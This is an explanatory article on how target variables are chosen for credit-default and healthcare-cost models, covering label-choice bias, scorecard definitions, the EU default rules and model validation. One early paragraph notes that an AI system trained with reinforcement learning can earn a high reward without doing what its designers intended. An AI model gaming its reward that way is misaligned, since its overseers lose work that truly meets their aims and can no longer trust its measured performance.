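# Choosing the target variable in credit and healthcare risk models, and what it teaches about reward design for AI

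## What is a target variable, and in what sense is it a proxy?

A target variable is the quantity that developers train a model to predict. A bank's model might predict whether a borrower will fall 90 days behind on payments, and a health insurer's might predict the size of a person's medical bills next year. The training method, called supervised learning, starts with past cases whose outcomes are on record. The recorded value for each case, such as "defaulted" or "$8,400", is its label. An algorithm then fits a formula that uses the other facts about each case to reproduce the labels as closely as possible. The finished model scores people whose outcomes are not yet known, and someone uses the scores to make decisions.

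People who use these models rarely want the label for its own sake. A lender wants to know who is creditworthy, and a hospital wants to know which patients need the most help, but no database has a column for either. Social scientists call a quantity that can't be measured directly a construct, and the measurable quantity used in its place a proxy. Jacobs and Wallach argued in *Measurement and Fairness* (2021) that computer scientists tend to treat the two as the same, and that many of the harms discussed as algorithmic unfairness result from mismatches between them.

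Developers use reinforcement learning to train general-purpose AI systems. In this method, a reward takes the place of the label used in supervised learning. The reward is a number that rates what the system did, and training pushes the system to increase it. The reward also stands in for something its designers could not record directly, such as whether an answer was really helpful, so a system can earn a high reward without doing what they wanted.

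### One loan applicant and one patient

Suppose a woman applies for a car loan. The lender wants to lend to people who will repay. The construct is creditworthiness, which *Presumption of Creditworthiness*, an article in the Michigan Law Review, describes as being likely to repay one's debts. To train a model, the lender needs a yes-or-no answer for thousands of earlier borrowers, so its analysts pick an event they can look up, such as any payment 90 days late within 24 months of the loan. Those 24 months are the performance window, the period after scoring in which the lender watches an account to see whether it turns bad. The model estimates from her income, debts and payment history that she has a 7% chance of such an event. The lender refuses everyone above 5%, so it refuses her.

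The label diverged from creditworthiness when the analysts chose which event to predict. Creditworthiness is a matter of degree, and borrowers can perform badly in many ways, so the Open Risk Manual's entry *Good-Bad Definition* treats the line between good and bad borrowers as a design decision. A borrower who misses three payments during a hospital stay but later repays everything with interest is labeled bad, while one who keeps up for 24 months by running up credit card debt and then stops paying in month 25 is labeled good. Applicants whom the lender rejected have no label.

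A hospital's high-risk care management programme offers additional resources to patients with complex conditions, such as diabetes combined with heart failure. The hospital wants to give places to the patients who will benefit most. According to Jacobs and Wallach, the designers of the models that hospitals use for this assume that the patients with the greatest needs will benefit most, and many also assume that the patients with the greatest needs are those with the highest costs. In those models, the label is a year's spending on a patient's care, in dollars, and the score is a prediction of next year's spending. The hospital then offers places to the patients with the highest scores.

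A medical bill reflects both how ill a patient is and how much treatment the patient gets. Someone with no car who lives 40 miles from the nearest clinic may be just as ill as someone who lives nearby and cost half as much to treat. In the best-known case, an algorithm that predicted cost understated the needs of Black patients. *Bridging Prediction and Intervention Problems in Social Systems* (2025) calls the general problem "proxy-construct mismatch". Its examples include graduation as a stand-in for academic success and hospital readmission as a stand-in for quality of care. The resulting error, often larger for one group than for another, is called label-choice bias.

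### Proxy inputs and noisy data are different problems

In arguments about discrimination, "proxy" usually means an input, not a target, that stands in for a protected trait, as a postcode can for race. *Written Testimony of Solon Barocas* (2015), which Barocas and Andrew Selbst prepared for the US Equal Employment Opportunity Commission, gives an example. Evolv, which sold software for predicting which employees would quit, found that the distance between home and workplace was one of the best predictors. Because American neighbourhoods are racially segregated, distance can also carry information about race, so Evolv excluded it. Barocas and Selbst describe models with this problem as "too good", because the troublesome input does predict the outcome.

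Removing an input does not fix a bad target. Without race, postcode and distance to the clinic, the hospital's model will still predict cost, and cost will still understate the need of the man without a car. Removing inputs is also an unreliable way to reduce unequal outcomes. *Big Data and Discrimination*, which covers automated credit pricing, warns that forbidding inputs can widen the price gap between groups. Gillis (2022), in *Input Fallacy*, lists imperfect measurement of the outcome as a cause of bias separate from unrepresentative data and from training on biased human decisions.

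Random error is the other thing that people confuse with a bad target. Jacobs and Wallach explain it with a ruler. Each measurement of a person's height equals the true height plus a small error,

$$\hat{h}_n = h + \epsilon_n,$$

and if the errors centre on zero, the average of many measurements converges on the true height. Heights that people report on dating websites behave differently. Both men and women exaggerate, but men do so more often and by more, so averaging a million profiles gives a precise wrong answer, and one that is more wrong for men.

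If a clerk mistypes bills at random, the errors make the hospital's model less precise, but more data will mostly average them out. Random errors in a yes-or-no label also do limited damage. If a lender miscodes a small share of accounts, and is equally likely to do so for every kind of borrower, the predicted probabilities move closer together but the ranking of borrowers by true risk stays the same. When patients don't receive treatment they need, however, their bills systematically understate that need, and collecting more billing records won't correct the error.

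### How a model can be accurate and still fail

A little notation makes the point exact. Let $Y^*$ be what a patient's care would cost in a year if he received everything he needed, $Y$ what it did cost, and $e$ the difference, so that $Y = Y^* + e$. A model trained to minimise squared error on the facts $X$ in the file approaches, as the data grow, the average label for people with those facts:

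$$E[Y \mid X] = E[Y^* \mid X] + E[e \mid X].$$

If $e$ is random noise, the last term is zero and the model predicts the average need. If $e$ depends on anything that $X$ reveals, such as where a patient lives or how often he has seen a doctor, the last term remains. More data or a better algorithm will estimate that term more exactly but won't remove it.

Suppose two patients each need $10,000 of care. One receives all of it. The other attends 60% of his appointments and costs $6,000. A perfect cost model predicts $10,000 and $6,000, so a programme that admits everyone with a predicted cost above $8,000 takes the first patient and leaves out the second. The model would also pass a calibration check, which compares predicted and realised values among cases with the same score, because patients predicted to cost $6,000 do cost $6,000 on average.

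Testing the model on cases kept out of training, the usual safeguard, doesn't reveal this error, because the test labels come from the same billing system and contain the same $e$. Passi and Barocas (2019), in *Problem Formulation and Fairness*, make this argument about police data, where developers often use arrests in place of crimes. When training and test data are wrong in the same way, they write, there is "simply no way to know when the model is making mistakes". That is a little too strong, because it applies only to a reviewer who has nothing but those labels. A reviewer who can compare the bills with blood tests or diagnoses can find some of the mistakes.

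When the main outcome is hard to measure, scientists and companies use proxy outcomes instead. According to *proxymate* (2026), a proxy can give systematically biased estimates even when it correlates strongly with the main outcome, and the standard statistical corrections can leave the bias unchanged or make it worse if the sample behind them was unrepresentative. *Falsifying Discriminant Validity of Predictive Algorithms* (2026) points out that evaluators commonly choose one reasonable proxy and treat it as the true target, even though their verdict depends heavily on which one they choose and it is unclear what level of performance on a proxy is good enough. They may also approve a model that is excellent at predicting something it should not predict, such as race or gender.

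A reviewer therefore needs evidence of construct validity, the degree to which a measure captures the intended construct. Jacobs and Wallach stress that validity is a matter of degree. There are tests for it, but in their account no single test can reduce it to a yes-or-no judgment.

### How people arrive at a target

The idea that choosing a target is a consequential decision in its own right predates the current literature on it. Barocas and Selbst made the point in *Big Data's Disparate Impact* (2016), a law review essay on American employment discrimination law. An employer who wants software to find "good" employees has to define "good" by something measurable, such as sales figures or length of service. Reasonable people will disagree about the definition, and, as Barocas and Selbst had told the Commission, some definitions may disadvantage protected groups more than others.

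The law does not reliably penalize a poor choice of target variable. An employer can defend a practice that disadvantages a protected group by showing that it predicts job outcomes, and these models are built to find such correlations. As Barocas and Selbst read the law, though, a court should first ask whether the predicted trait matters to the job, so an employer could be liable for specifying the problem carelessly, even if the model is accurate.

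Problem formulation is Passi and Barocas's name for turning a broad goal into a question that a model can answer by predicting the value of a variable. *Toward Operationalizing Pipeline-aware ML Fairness* (2023) also includes the choice of inputs and of the population to make predictions about. One of the two researchers spent six months as a data scientist at a large American e-commerce company and observed a project at a subsidiary they call CarCorp. CarCorp collected the details of people with poor credit who wanted to buy a car and sold those details to dealers as "leads". Its managers wanted better leads.

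The staff agreed that a good lead was one a dealer could finance, and planned to predict each dealer's decisions. Few dealers shared those decisions, so the team turned to credit scores, which it had for about a tenth of its leads and only as ranges. It then narrowed the target to whether a score was above 500, because approval was much more likely above that point, according to market research and trade wisdom. Passi and Barocas call the result a "chain of proxies". The models did barely better than chance for people with scores near 500, and the company halted the project.

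Each step was a sensible response to missing data, but the steps changed who would gain. Matching leads to dealers would have given most applicants some chance of reaching a lender, while the 500 rule would have dropped everyone with a score below 500, including people whom dealers had financed before. Passi and Barocas decline to call the matching version fairer, since it would also have reproduced whatever prejudices the dealers had. When a business analyst later explained the failure, he talked about the difficulty of telling one low credit score from another and no longer mentioned the original question of what makes a lead good.

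This was one project in one company, and it never reached customers. Guerdan, Saxena and colleagues (2025), in *Measurement as Bricolage*, found similar habits in interviews with fifteen data scientists in education and health care, a small sample drawn from the researchers' own professional networks. The interviewees weighed validity against predictive performance, simplicity, cost and ease of transfer to other institutions. Some reused a target from an earlier project. For example, one proposed to predict whether university applicants would earn a grade average above 3.0, because other admissions teams had done so.

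They were also stricter about accuracy than about validity. One interviewee would go ahead only with a model that reached 0.7 on a standard ranking measure, the probability that the model places a random positive case above a random negative one (guessing gives 0.5). No one had a comparable cut-off for validity, and several tolerated known flaws if the stakes seemed low or the alternative was too complicated. Guerdan and colleagues suggest a plausible reason, which is that predictive performance, unlike validity, can be reduced to a single number. Dividing the work between developers and managers may make the problem worse. *FairTargetSim* (2024), which presents a tool for comparing hiring models built on different targets, observes that developers may take the target as given while managers do not realise that anyone had to choose it.

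### Who checks the choice

Large banks question choices like these through independent validation, in which qualified people who did not build a model review it and have the standing to get it changed. The Federal Reserve's *Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2026), published with two other US regulators in April, describes two relevant parts of this work. The review of conceptual soundness examines a model's design, assumptions, judgements and data. Outcomes analysis compares the model's outputs with what happened.

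The choice of target is a design decision, so it belongs under conceptual soundness. The guidance also warns that a sound model with accurate outputs can still carry high risk if people misuse it, and it recommends that development begin with a clear statement of purpose, which a validator can check the target against. Outcomes analysis can expose a bad target too, but only if the validator uses an outcome other than the training label. For example, comparing predicted 90-day defaults with actual ones tests how well a bank's model predicts those defaults, but not whether they are a good target.

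## How do lenders and regulators define default?

Lenders choose which payment histories count as failures when they build a scorecard. A scorecard is a model that adds up points for facts such as income and past arrears to estimate the odds that a borrower will repay. When a bank uses a model to calculate the capital it must hold against losses, regulators mostly decide which payment histories count as failures.

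### Building a scorecard label

Analysts start with the observation point, the date on which the model makes its prediction. This is the day someone applies if the scorecard is used for applications, and it can be the end of any month if the scorecard is used to monitor existing customers. The model's inputs can include only facts the lender knew on that date, because the lender won't know about a payment missed three months later when it needs the score.

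The performance window begins at the observation point. Lee and Lee (2025), in *A Behavioral Scorecard Model Using Survival Analysis*, say that conventional scorecards use a window of two or three years and record each loan's status only at the end. A borrower who falls 90 days behind in month 10 and catches up by month 20 would therefore count as good in month 24, but he would count as bad if analysts used the worst status he ever reached. Lee and Lee used the worst status in their study of American mortgages, counting a loan as bad if it became 60 or more days late at any point in 36 months.

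Next, the analysts define "bad". In *Intelligent Credit Scoring*, a 2017 SAS handbook, Naeem Siddiqi treats this as a business decision because the scorecard exists to improve lending. He warns that the definition of the target, like the choice of inputs or cut-off score, affects other parts of the company, and he advises developers to work out those effects with the people who will use the scores.

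Many lenders use a third class, indeterminate, for accounts that ran into some trouble but not enough to count as bad. If bad means 90 days late and good means never 60 days late, then a borrower who reached 75 days late and recovered is indeterminate. Analysts often drop such accounts from the training data to give the model a clear contrast between good and bad. But the lender will still have to score applicants who later turn out to be indeterminate, so a test that also leaves out these cases will make the model look better at separating borrowers than it will be in use.

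Analysts also exclude some accounts, typically unused cards, loans to the lender's own staff, and frauds. Most lenders model fraud separately because a person who never meant to repay poses a different problem from one who lost a job. Some exclusions are riskier. For example, excluding everyone who received payment relief may remove many of the borrowers in the most trouble.

Vintage analysis helps with the length of the window. A vintage is a group of accounts opened in the same period, and the analysts plot the share that has gone bad against the months since opening. In an invented sample of 10,000 accounts, suppose that the running total of accounts that have reached 90 days late looks like this:

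| Months since opening | Accounts that have gone bad | Bad rate |
|---|---|---|
| 6 | 30 | 0.3% |
| 12 | 110 | 1.1% |
| 18 | 185 | 1.85% |
| 24 | 230 | 2.3% |
| 30 | 246 | 2.46% |
| 36 | 250 | 2.5% |

The curve flattens after month 24. A 24-month window identifies 230 of the 250 bad accounts, and waiting another year for the last 20 would force the lender to train on older loans. With a 12-month window, the lender could use newer data but would label 140 of the 250 as good. Those 140 may also differ from the 110 that went bad in the first year. For example, people who borrow more than they can afford tend to miss payments soon, while illness or a lost job can lead to missed payments at any time.

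The share of loans that go bad varies a great deal between vintages, even when the definition stays fixed. Lee and Lee's data came from Freddie Mac, a company that buys home loans from American lenders. By their 60-day definition, 5.1% of the 357,132 loans made in 2018 went bad and 5.7% of the 403,324 made in 2019, compared with 2.7% of the 501,132 made in 2020 and 2.6% of the 613,717 made in 2021. The pandemic is a likely reason, since the borrowers from 2018 and 2019 were already repaying when it began, though the counts alone can't prove it. The newest loans also had slightly less time to fail, because the data end in September 2024, 33 months after the last loans were made. A lender that trained a model only on the 2019 loans would have expected more than twice as many bad loans as the 2021 vintage produced.

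Lee and Lee avoid some of the difficulty by giving each loan a label for every month. They estimate a hazard rate $h_t$, the chance that a loan defaults in month $t$ given that it is still active and has not defaulted before. The chance of default within $T$ months is then

$$P(T) = 1 - \prod_{t=1}^{T}(1 - h_t).$$

For example, if the hazard is 0.1% a month, the chance of default over 24 months is about 2.4%. The method can use loans too recent to have been observed for the full window, and it also estimates when defaults will happen. The lender still has to decide how late a payment must be before the loan counts as a default.

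### How late is bad?

Analysts choose that cut-off using roll rates, the share of accounts at one stage of lateness that go on to the next. Suppose that 1,000 of the 10,000 accounts in the invented sample reach 30 days late at some point, 400 reach 60 days and 250 reach 90 days. The lender writes off 180 of those 250, meaning that it stops expecting payment and records the loss.

| Stage | Accounts that reach it | Share that go on to the next stage |
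|---|---|---|
| 30 days late | 1,000 | 40% |
| 60 days late | 400 | 62.5% |
| 90 days late | 250 | 72% |
| Written off | 180 | |

Most of the borrowers who are 30 days late get no worse, so that cut-off would mostly catch people who forgot a bill or had one bad month. From 60 days on, most accounts deteriorate. Both 60 and 90 days are therefore defensible, and they give quite different labels:

| | Bad at 60 days | Bad at 90 days |
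|---|---|---|
| Bad accounts | 400 | 250 |
| Bad rate | 4.0% | 2.5% |
| Bad accounts never written off | 220 (55%) | 70 (28%) |

The 60-day label gives the model 400 examples of failure to learn from instead of 250, and they appear at least a month earlier, so the lender can use more recent loans. But 220 of the 400 borrowers it marks as bad never caused a write-off. The model will learn whatever those borrowers have in common with the 180 who did, and part of that may be a sign of irregular income, which makes people late without making them unable to pay. If seasonal workers often fall two months behind in winter and catch up in spring, an accurate model of the 60-day label will give them poor scores.

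The 90-day label removes 150 of those false alarms and keeps all 180 write-offs, but it gives the analysts fewer cases and makes them wait longer for them. They could also use write-offs alone, which would leave 180 cases and no false alarms by this measure. But they shouldn't then treat write-offs as an exact record of who could repay, because write-offs also depend on the lender. Each lender decides when to write off a debt, and one with a larger collections department will collect from some borrowers whom another would have given up on.

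The better label depends on how the lender uses the score. A 60-day label is attractive for choosing whom to call with an offer of help, because a needless call does little harm. The 220 people who recovered matter much more when the lender is deciding whom to refuse.

### The European definition

Banks allowed to use their own models to calculate capital requirements estimate a probability of default (PD), the chance that a borrower defaults within a year, and a loss given default (LGD), the share of the debt that the bank then loses. If each bank chose its own definition of default, a PD of 2% at one could describe the same borrowers as a PD of 3% at another. The European Banking Authority (EBA), the EU agency that writes detailed rules for banks, found that banks' practices differed and published guidelines in 2016 to make them more uniform. According to Mondaq's *European Banking Authority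 publishes final guidelines on application of definition of default*, the EBA set 1 January 2021 as the date for applying the guidelines because some banks would need extensive work to change their systems.

Article 178 of the Capital Requirements Regulation, the EU law on how much capital banks must hold, defines default. Austria's financial regulator, the FMA, explains in *Default* that a borrower is in default if they are more than 90 days past due on a material debt to the bank, or if the bank considers them unlikely to pay in full unless the bank takes a step such as selling the collateral.

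The word "material" excludes trivial arrears. Under a separate 2018 EU regulation, the 90 days begin only when the overdue amount exceeds both an absolute limit, at most €100 for retail borrowers and €500 for others, and a relative limit, normally 1% of everything the borrower owes the bank. Suppose a woman owes €20,000 on a car loan and misses a payment of €150. That is more than €100 but less than €200, which is 1% of her debt, so the count doesn't start. When she misses the next payment a month later, she is €300 behind and the count begins. If she pays nothing more, she defaults about four months after the first missed payment.

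The other condition, unlikeliness to pay, covers borrowers who are in trouble before they are 90 days late. Signs include bankruptcy and the bank's sale of the debt at a material loss, which the EBA's guidelines set at more than 5%. The bank can't count on selling collateral when it judges whether a borrower will pay. A couple with no income and a valuable house would be in default if they couldn't be expected to pay without the sale of the house, even though the bank might lose little after selling it. European law thus treats the likelihood of payment separately from the size of the bank's loss, which LGD measures.

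A borrower who catches up does not leave default at once. Deloitte's *FSI news October 2016* (2016) gives the minimum probation period as three months, or one year if the bank had restructured the debt because the borrower was in distress. Without a probation period, someone who kept slipping in and out of arrears could appear in the data as several defaults and recoveries. When the EBA first proposed these periods, the European Banking Federation, which represents banks, objected that they were too long. It argued that banks are in the best position to recognise a recovery, and that the EBA should choose a period that keeps repeat defaults low. With that criterion, one could at least test the length of probation against data.

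The Basel Committee, which sets international standards for bank regulation, uses the same two conditions, but countries have applied them differently. Under the rule US regulators adopted in 2007 for large banks using their own models, a household's credit card debt or mortgage is in default once it is 180 days overdue, and other retail loans after 120 days, unless the bank writes off part of the debt sooner. European law once let national authorities use 180 days instead of 90 for some loans, including mortgages. Slides from the EBA's *Public Hearing* (2025) list the removal of that option from the guidelines, although a special treatment for public bodies remains.

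### When a lender agrees to accept less

The most disputed part of the European definition concerns borrowers who keep up with payments because the bank has changed what they owe. Regulators call such concessions forbearance. The EBA explained at the hearing that a concession puts the borrower in default if the borrower is in financial difficulty or about to be, the bank has restructured the debt, and the restructuring costs the bank more than 1% of the loan's net present value.

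Net present value is what a series of future payments is worth today, given that money received later is worth less. The bank discounts the payments it expected before the change ($NPV_0$) and those it expects afterwards ($NPV_1$), using the loan's original effective interest rate both times, and calculates

$$D = \frac{NPV_0 - NPV_1}{NPV_0}.$$

Suppose a man owes €100,000 at 4% and loses his job. The bank lets him stop paying for 12 months, charges no interest for that year, and then resumes the old schedule. Every payment arrives a year late, so each is worth 1/1.04 of what it was:

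$$NPV_1 = \frac{100{,}000}{1.04} \approx 96{,}154, \qquad D \approx 3.8\%.$$

The concession costs the bank roughly 4%, almost four times the limit, so the man is in default even if he never misses a payment under the new schedule. If the bank had kept charging interest during the pause, including interest on the unpaid interest, $D$ would be zero, and the same 12 months without payments would not count as a default unless there were other evidence that he could not pay.

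Many real concessions fall between the two. The Banking Stakeholder Group (2025), a panel of outside interests that advises the EBA, worked through some examples in an October opinion. In one, the bank suspends payments for a year on a loan at 5%, and the borrower repays the missed interest in equal parts over the rest of the loan, with no interest charged on it. The group puts the cost to the bank at 1.45% for a 20-year loan and 0.86% for a 10-year one, so the pause counts as a default only on the 20-year loan. The 0.86% looks too high, because the method that reproduces the 1.45% gives about 0.6% for the 10-year loan on the group's stated dates, but both figures are below the limit. In another example, cutting the rate on the 20-year loan from 5% to 4.8% saves the borrower about €20 a month and costs the bank 1.24%, so it also counts as a default.

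CRR III, the EU's 2024 revision of the capital rules, required the EBA to reconsider, taking into account the need to encourage early and meaningful restructuring. The EBA also had to consider giving banks enough flexibility in deciding when a concession reduces the debt. It had already been discussing the matter for some years. In 2024 it held a round table with banks and asked their associations for evidence, and in 2025 it consulted on a draft that kept the 1% threshold.

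### The case for a higher limit

The Banking Stakeholder Group was divided, and its opinion sets out both positions. The members who wanted change argued that a rigid limit deters banks from helping people. A bank may decide against offering a useful concession if it expects the concession to create a default, which brings extra provisions, monitoring and reporting. A borrower in default finds new credit harder to get and more expensive, and other lenders may be allowed to restrict existing credit lines. Default can also rule out public aid. Several pandemic support schemes in Germany, Italy and Spain excluded borrowers who were already in default or in difficulty. The default label could therefore turn a temporary problem into a lasting one.

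The same members said that $D$ was meant as a proxy for how material a concession is, but that it responds to factors that have little to do with the borrower, such as the length of the loan and national law. Where a country restricts interest on interest, a bank that only postpones payments has to lose money on the delay, so $D$ can exceed 1% even though the bank has forgiven nothing. A firm might also replace an expensive overdraft with a cheaper loan secured on its premises. The lower rate reduces the net present value, but the firm is now better able to pay and the bank has new collateral.

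Their argument about interest rates is weaker. They claimed that loans made when rates were high face a stricter test, because the same concession then reduces a loan's value by more. That is true of an interest-free pause, which would reduce the value of a loan at 8% by 7.4%. But the group's own examples show the reverse for a rate cut. With nine years left, a cut of a quarter of a percentage point reduces the value of a loan at 5% by 1.04% and that of a loan at 8% by 0.99%, so only the borrower at 5% is classed as in default.

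These members also found no good analysis behind the 1% limit. The EBA's slides partly support this complaint, since they say the 1% was initially intended to capture rounding error. According to the group, a research unit of the European Parliament reached a similar conclusion in July 2025 and said that the EBA's framework failed to reflect what legislators wanted. Other members replied that the unit does not speak for the Parliament. Those who wanted change preferred to drop the limit and rely on the existing criteria for non-performing loans. Failing that, they wanted a higher ceiling, with each bank setting its own limit below it based on the length of the loan or the level of interest rates.

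### Why the EBA kept 1%

On 7 May 2026 the EBA (2026) announced that it would keep the limit. It said the rule does not misclassify borrowers, because it applies only to those in financial difficulty and only to restructurings that cause a loss. It also said a higher limit could make banks' estimates of capital and provisions less reliable, and that banks would have to pay to redevelop and revalidate their models.

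At the hearing the previous September, the EBA had given an example of the defaults that a higher limit on restructuring losses would miss. Two borrowers are both behind by more than 1% of their debt. One gets no help and defaults after 90 days. The other gets a restructuring just before day 90 that costs the bank between 1% and 2%. If the limit were 2%, the second borrower would not be in default, although both had fallen equally far behind. A bank could therefore restructure loans just before day 90 to keep its default count down. Setting the limits for both arrears and restructuring losses at 1% reduces the incentive to do so.

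Members of the Banking Stakeholder Group who supported the EBA mainly feared "evergreening", in which a bank keeps easing the terms for a borrower who will never repay so that it can put off admitting the loss. They thought banks would design concessions to stay just below whatever limit applied. A higher limit leaves more room for this, especially if the bank does it repeatedly. With a 5% limit, a bank could give up 4% of a loan's value twice, losing almost 8%, without exceeding the limit, unless the rule added the concessions together. If each bank could choose its own limit, supervisors could no longer compare default rates between banks, and making that comparison possible was much of the reason for having common guidelines.

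They also responded to the overdraft example, saying that if the new collateral makes the loan safer, the bank's later estimates of PD and LGD will reflect this, so there is no need to change what counts as default. This addresses the bank's capital better than the firm's situation, because the firm is in default in the meantime and may be unable to borrow elsewhere.

The evidence does not settle who is right about deterrence. Some members pointed out that since 2016 banks have known that a concession above 1% means default, so they may have saved such concessions for people in severe distress and refused them to people with short-lived problems. A study finding that most borrowers above the limit went on to fail would then seem to confirm that 1% identifies bad borrowers, even though the rule had affected which borrowers received those concessions. Other members replied that this flaw in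 the data does not justify a higher limit, and one camp called the proposal a solution in search of a problem. Both points are fair, and the group accepted that the available data make it hard to say whether banks have wrongly classified any borrowers as in default.

Even perfect data would not settle some of the disagreement, because the two sides want the label to measure different things. Those who wanted a looser rule think default should mean that the borrower is unlikely to repay. By that standard, it is a mistake to label someone as defaulted if they need a year of easier terms and then pay every instalment. The EBA and its supporters want the label to record the bank's loss. According to the EBA's slides, banks use losses on observed defaults to predict future unexpected losses, so a loss caused by a borrower's difficulties should be in the data whether or not the borrower later recovers.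 This is also why the EBA could say that the rule causes no misclassification. If default includes any loss above 1% on a troubled borrower, labelling such a borrower as defaulted is correct by definition. The claim is weaker as an answer to the critics because it assumes the definition they were disputing.

In the same decision, the EBA relaxed a different limit. In non-recourse factoring, a firm sells its unpaid invoices to a bank, which then collects from the firm's customers and bears the loss if they don't pay. Customers often pay invoices late for administrative reasons. The EBA extended the special treatment of late invoices from 30 days to 90. It did so partly to reduce incorrect default classifications, accepting that the number of days late was poor evidence here that a borrower was in trouble.

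### What happens to PD and LGD when the definition changes

A stricter definition, meaning one that counts more borrowers as defaulted, almost automatically raises PD. It often lowers LGD, because the additional defaults tend to be milder. In the invented sample, for example, suppose that all 10,000 accounts have the same balance, and that the lender loses 60% of it on each of the 180 accounts it writes off and nothing on the rest.

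| | Default at 90 days | Default at 60 days |
|---|---|---|
| PD | 2.5% | 4.0% |
| LGD | 180/250 × 60% = 43.2% | 180/400 × 60% = 27% |
| Expected loss (PD × LGD) | 1.08% | 1.08% |

The expected loss is the same because the borrowers have not changed. The stricter label spreads the same losses over more defaults. In practice, LGD may fall by less than this, because the bank still spends money collecting from late payers who recover, and money repaid late is worth less.

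In the Basel formula for ordinary retail loans, however, the capital requirement rises in proportion to LGD but less than in proportion to PD. If the figures in the table were one-year estimates, the requirement would be about 4.7% of the loans with the 90-day definition and 3.1% with the 60-day one. The stricter 60-day definition would therefore reduce the capital held against loans that are not yet in default. Other rules limit this effect. Banks must estimate LGD for an economic downturn and hold capital for loans already in default, and regulators set minimum values. Still, a reviewer can't assume that a definition that counts more loans as defaults is more cautious.

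The two expected losses matched only because the additional defaults cost nothing. Concessions on restructured loans can cost the bank money, which is the best argument for the EBA's position. Suppose that another 100 borrowers get concessions that cost the bank 3% of their loans, and all of them then pay as agreed. With a limit of 1% and the 90-day definition, the bank now has 350 defaults. PD rises to 3.5%, LGD falls to about 32%, and the expected loss rises slightly, to 1.11%. With a limit of 5%, those 100 borrowers don't count as defaults, so their losses enter neither PD nor LGD and the estimate stays at 1.08%. The gap is small here, but a bank that gave such concessions to many of its customers in a recession could miss substantial losses. According to the Banking Stakeholder Group, the EBA's consultation paper made the same point about losses of between 1% and 5%.

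A new definition also leaves a bank with data labelled under the old one. If the bank mixes old and new labels, its model will learn from borrowers who behaved identically but are labelled differently. Under the EBA's *Guidelines on default definition* (2016), banks should add data with the new labels to the historical period behind their estimates. Until all the data in that period follows a single definition, banks must check whether the safety margin they add to the estimates is large enough. A bank can sometimes avoid the wait by relabelling its old loans, if it kept records of the daily arrears and the terms of each restructuring.

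The amended guidelines apply from 19 October 2026, according to Regulation Tomorrow's *EBA publishes official translation of amended guidelines* (2026). National authorities had until 17 September to tell the EBA whether they comply or intend to comply, or why they do not. Banks that buy invoices may have to relabel some customers, but the 1% limit for restructured loans is unchanged.

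## What does a bank validator check in a default definition?

Validators review a default definition after the bank's developers or a regulator has chosen it. American guidance leaves the choice to the bank and hardly mentions it. European law fixes most of the definition, and supervisors explain in great detail how to apply it. In both places, validators take the definition as given when they run routine tests on a model.

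### The American guidance

From April 2011, American validators worked from SR 11-7, a supervisory letter on model risk. On 17 April 2026 the Federal Reserve replaced it with SR 26-2, the revised guidance described earlier. The Federal Reserve issued the new guidance with the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation and the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), which supervises national banks. The three agencies expect it to matter most to banks with more than $30 billion in assets, and they excluded generative and agentic AI.

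The agencies say that a model's statement of purpose guides the choice of data, methods and tests. When validators review conceptual soundness, they assess "key modeling choices, assumptions, qualitative judgments, and data selection". A definition of "bad" involves all four, because developers choose an event, assume that it tracks repayment, judge how late is too late, and decide which accounts to leave out. The agencies also list comparing alternative assumptions among the tests that developers may run, and a different cut-off for lateness is one such assumption.

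US bank regulators use the term "effective challenge" for critical analysis by objective experts who have the technical knowledge, independence, and standing in the organisation to get a model changed. Standing matters more for a bad target than for most flaws, because a developer can correct a coding error in an afternoon, but a new label means rebuilding the model.

However, the agencies never ask in the guidance how a lender defined default, and they state that non-compliance "will not result in supervisory criticism". They add in a footnote that they may still act against violations of law, or against unsafe or unsound practices that stem from poor management of model risk. So a validator can cite the guidance to justify asking about the target, but the bank can usually ignore the question without getting into trouble with its supervisor.

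On the same day, the OCC withdrew older examination guidance that was closer to the subject, *Credit Scoring Models* (1997). It did so in *Model Risk Management* (2026), the bulletin that accompanied the new guidance. The 1997 guidance had told banks to check that the people in the development data resembled their current customers, to compare expected with actual results, and to track how often staff overrode the score.

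The OCC had asked almost nothing about the definition of "bad". It noted that scoring models apply the bank's own definition of good and bad accounts, and it equated bad accounts with serious delinquencies. In one remark relevant to the performance window, it observed that the creditworthiness of accepted applicants normally takes up to 18 to 24 months to become apparent. An examiner could have used this to question a 12-month label, but the OCC was explaining why banks are slow to notice changes in the market.

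The OCC was more demanding about inputs than about targets. It would accept an input that put a protected group at a disadvantage if the input was statistically related to loan performance and had "an understandable relationship to an individual applicant's creditworthiness". The second condition tests whether the input makes sense as a measure. Banks did not have to show the same for loan performance itself, so rescinding the document did not remove a check on targets.

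### Applying the European definition exactly

In the euro area, large banks need the European Central Bank's permission to calculate capital requirements with their own models. In its guide to internal models, last updated in June, the ECB (2026) explains how it interprets the law. Article 178 already defines default, so the guide's chapter on the subject covers whether a bank has applied that definition correctly.

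A bank has to consider everything a borrower owes to any company in the bank's group. Suppose a man has a mortgage with a bank and a car loan with its subsidiary. If his arrears on the car loan are material and last more than 90 days, he is in default on both loans. For retail customers, a bank may apply the definition loan by loan instead, but signs that concern the person, such as bankruptcy, still count for all of that person's loans. A couple with a joint loan counts as a different borrower from either partner alone. The couple and the two partners tend to default together, and the ECB warns that this can bias tests of a PD model that assume defaults are independent.

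The bank must record the default at the start of the 91st consecutive day of material arrears. The ECB rejects shortcuts such as waiting for three missed monthly payments, which can flag the wrong borrowers. Suppose a €20,000 loan has instalments of €400 due on the first of each month. One borrower misses the payments for January, February and March, then pays everything she owes on 20 March. The shortcut puts her in default on 1 March, when she is 59 days late, but under the day count she never defaults. Another borrower misses January's payment and never makes it up, but makes every later payment on time. The shortcut never puts him in default because he never has three payments outstanding. Under the day count he defaults in early April, because a material amount has been overdue since January. A validator who compared only the number of defaults would miss both errors, because they cancel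 out.

A bank that counts days past due exactly can also be slow to recognise a default. On an interest-only mortgage of €300,000 at 3%, the borrower pays €750 a month, but arrears become material only above €3,000, or 1% of the debt. The count therefore starts only when she misses a fifth payment, and she defaults about seven months after the first missed payment. The ECB still applies the normal count to such loans, and it tells banks that want to recognise these defaults earlier to add their own signs of unlikeliness to pay.

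The ECB expects every bank to add to the law's list of signs that a borrower is unlikely to repay, using signs that suit each type of loan. For example, if the borrower will repay a loan by selling an asset, the bank should consider whether anyone would buy the asset and at what price. These judgements make the label depend partly on who does the labelling. Wherever human judgement determines the value of a target variable, the ECB expects clear guidelines and regular analyses to ensure that different people do not label cases in systematically different ways. A validator can check this by giving several loan officers the same 50 files. Disagreement would show that the label is unreliable, though officers who agree may still share a mistaken idea of who can repay.

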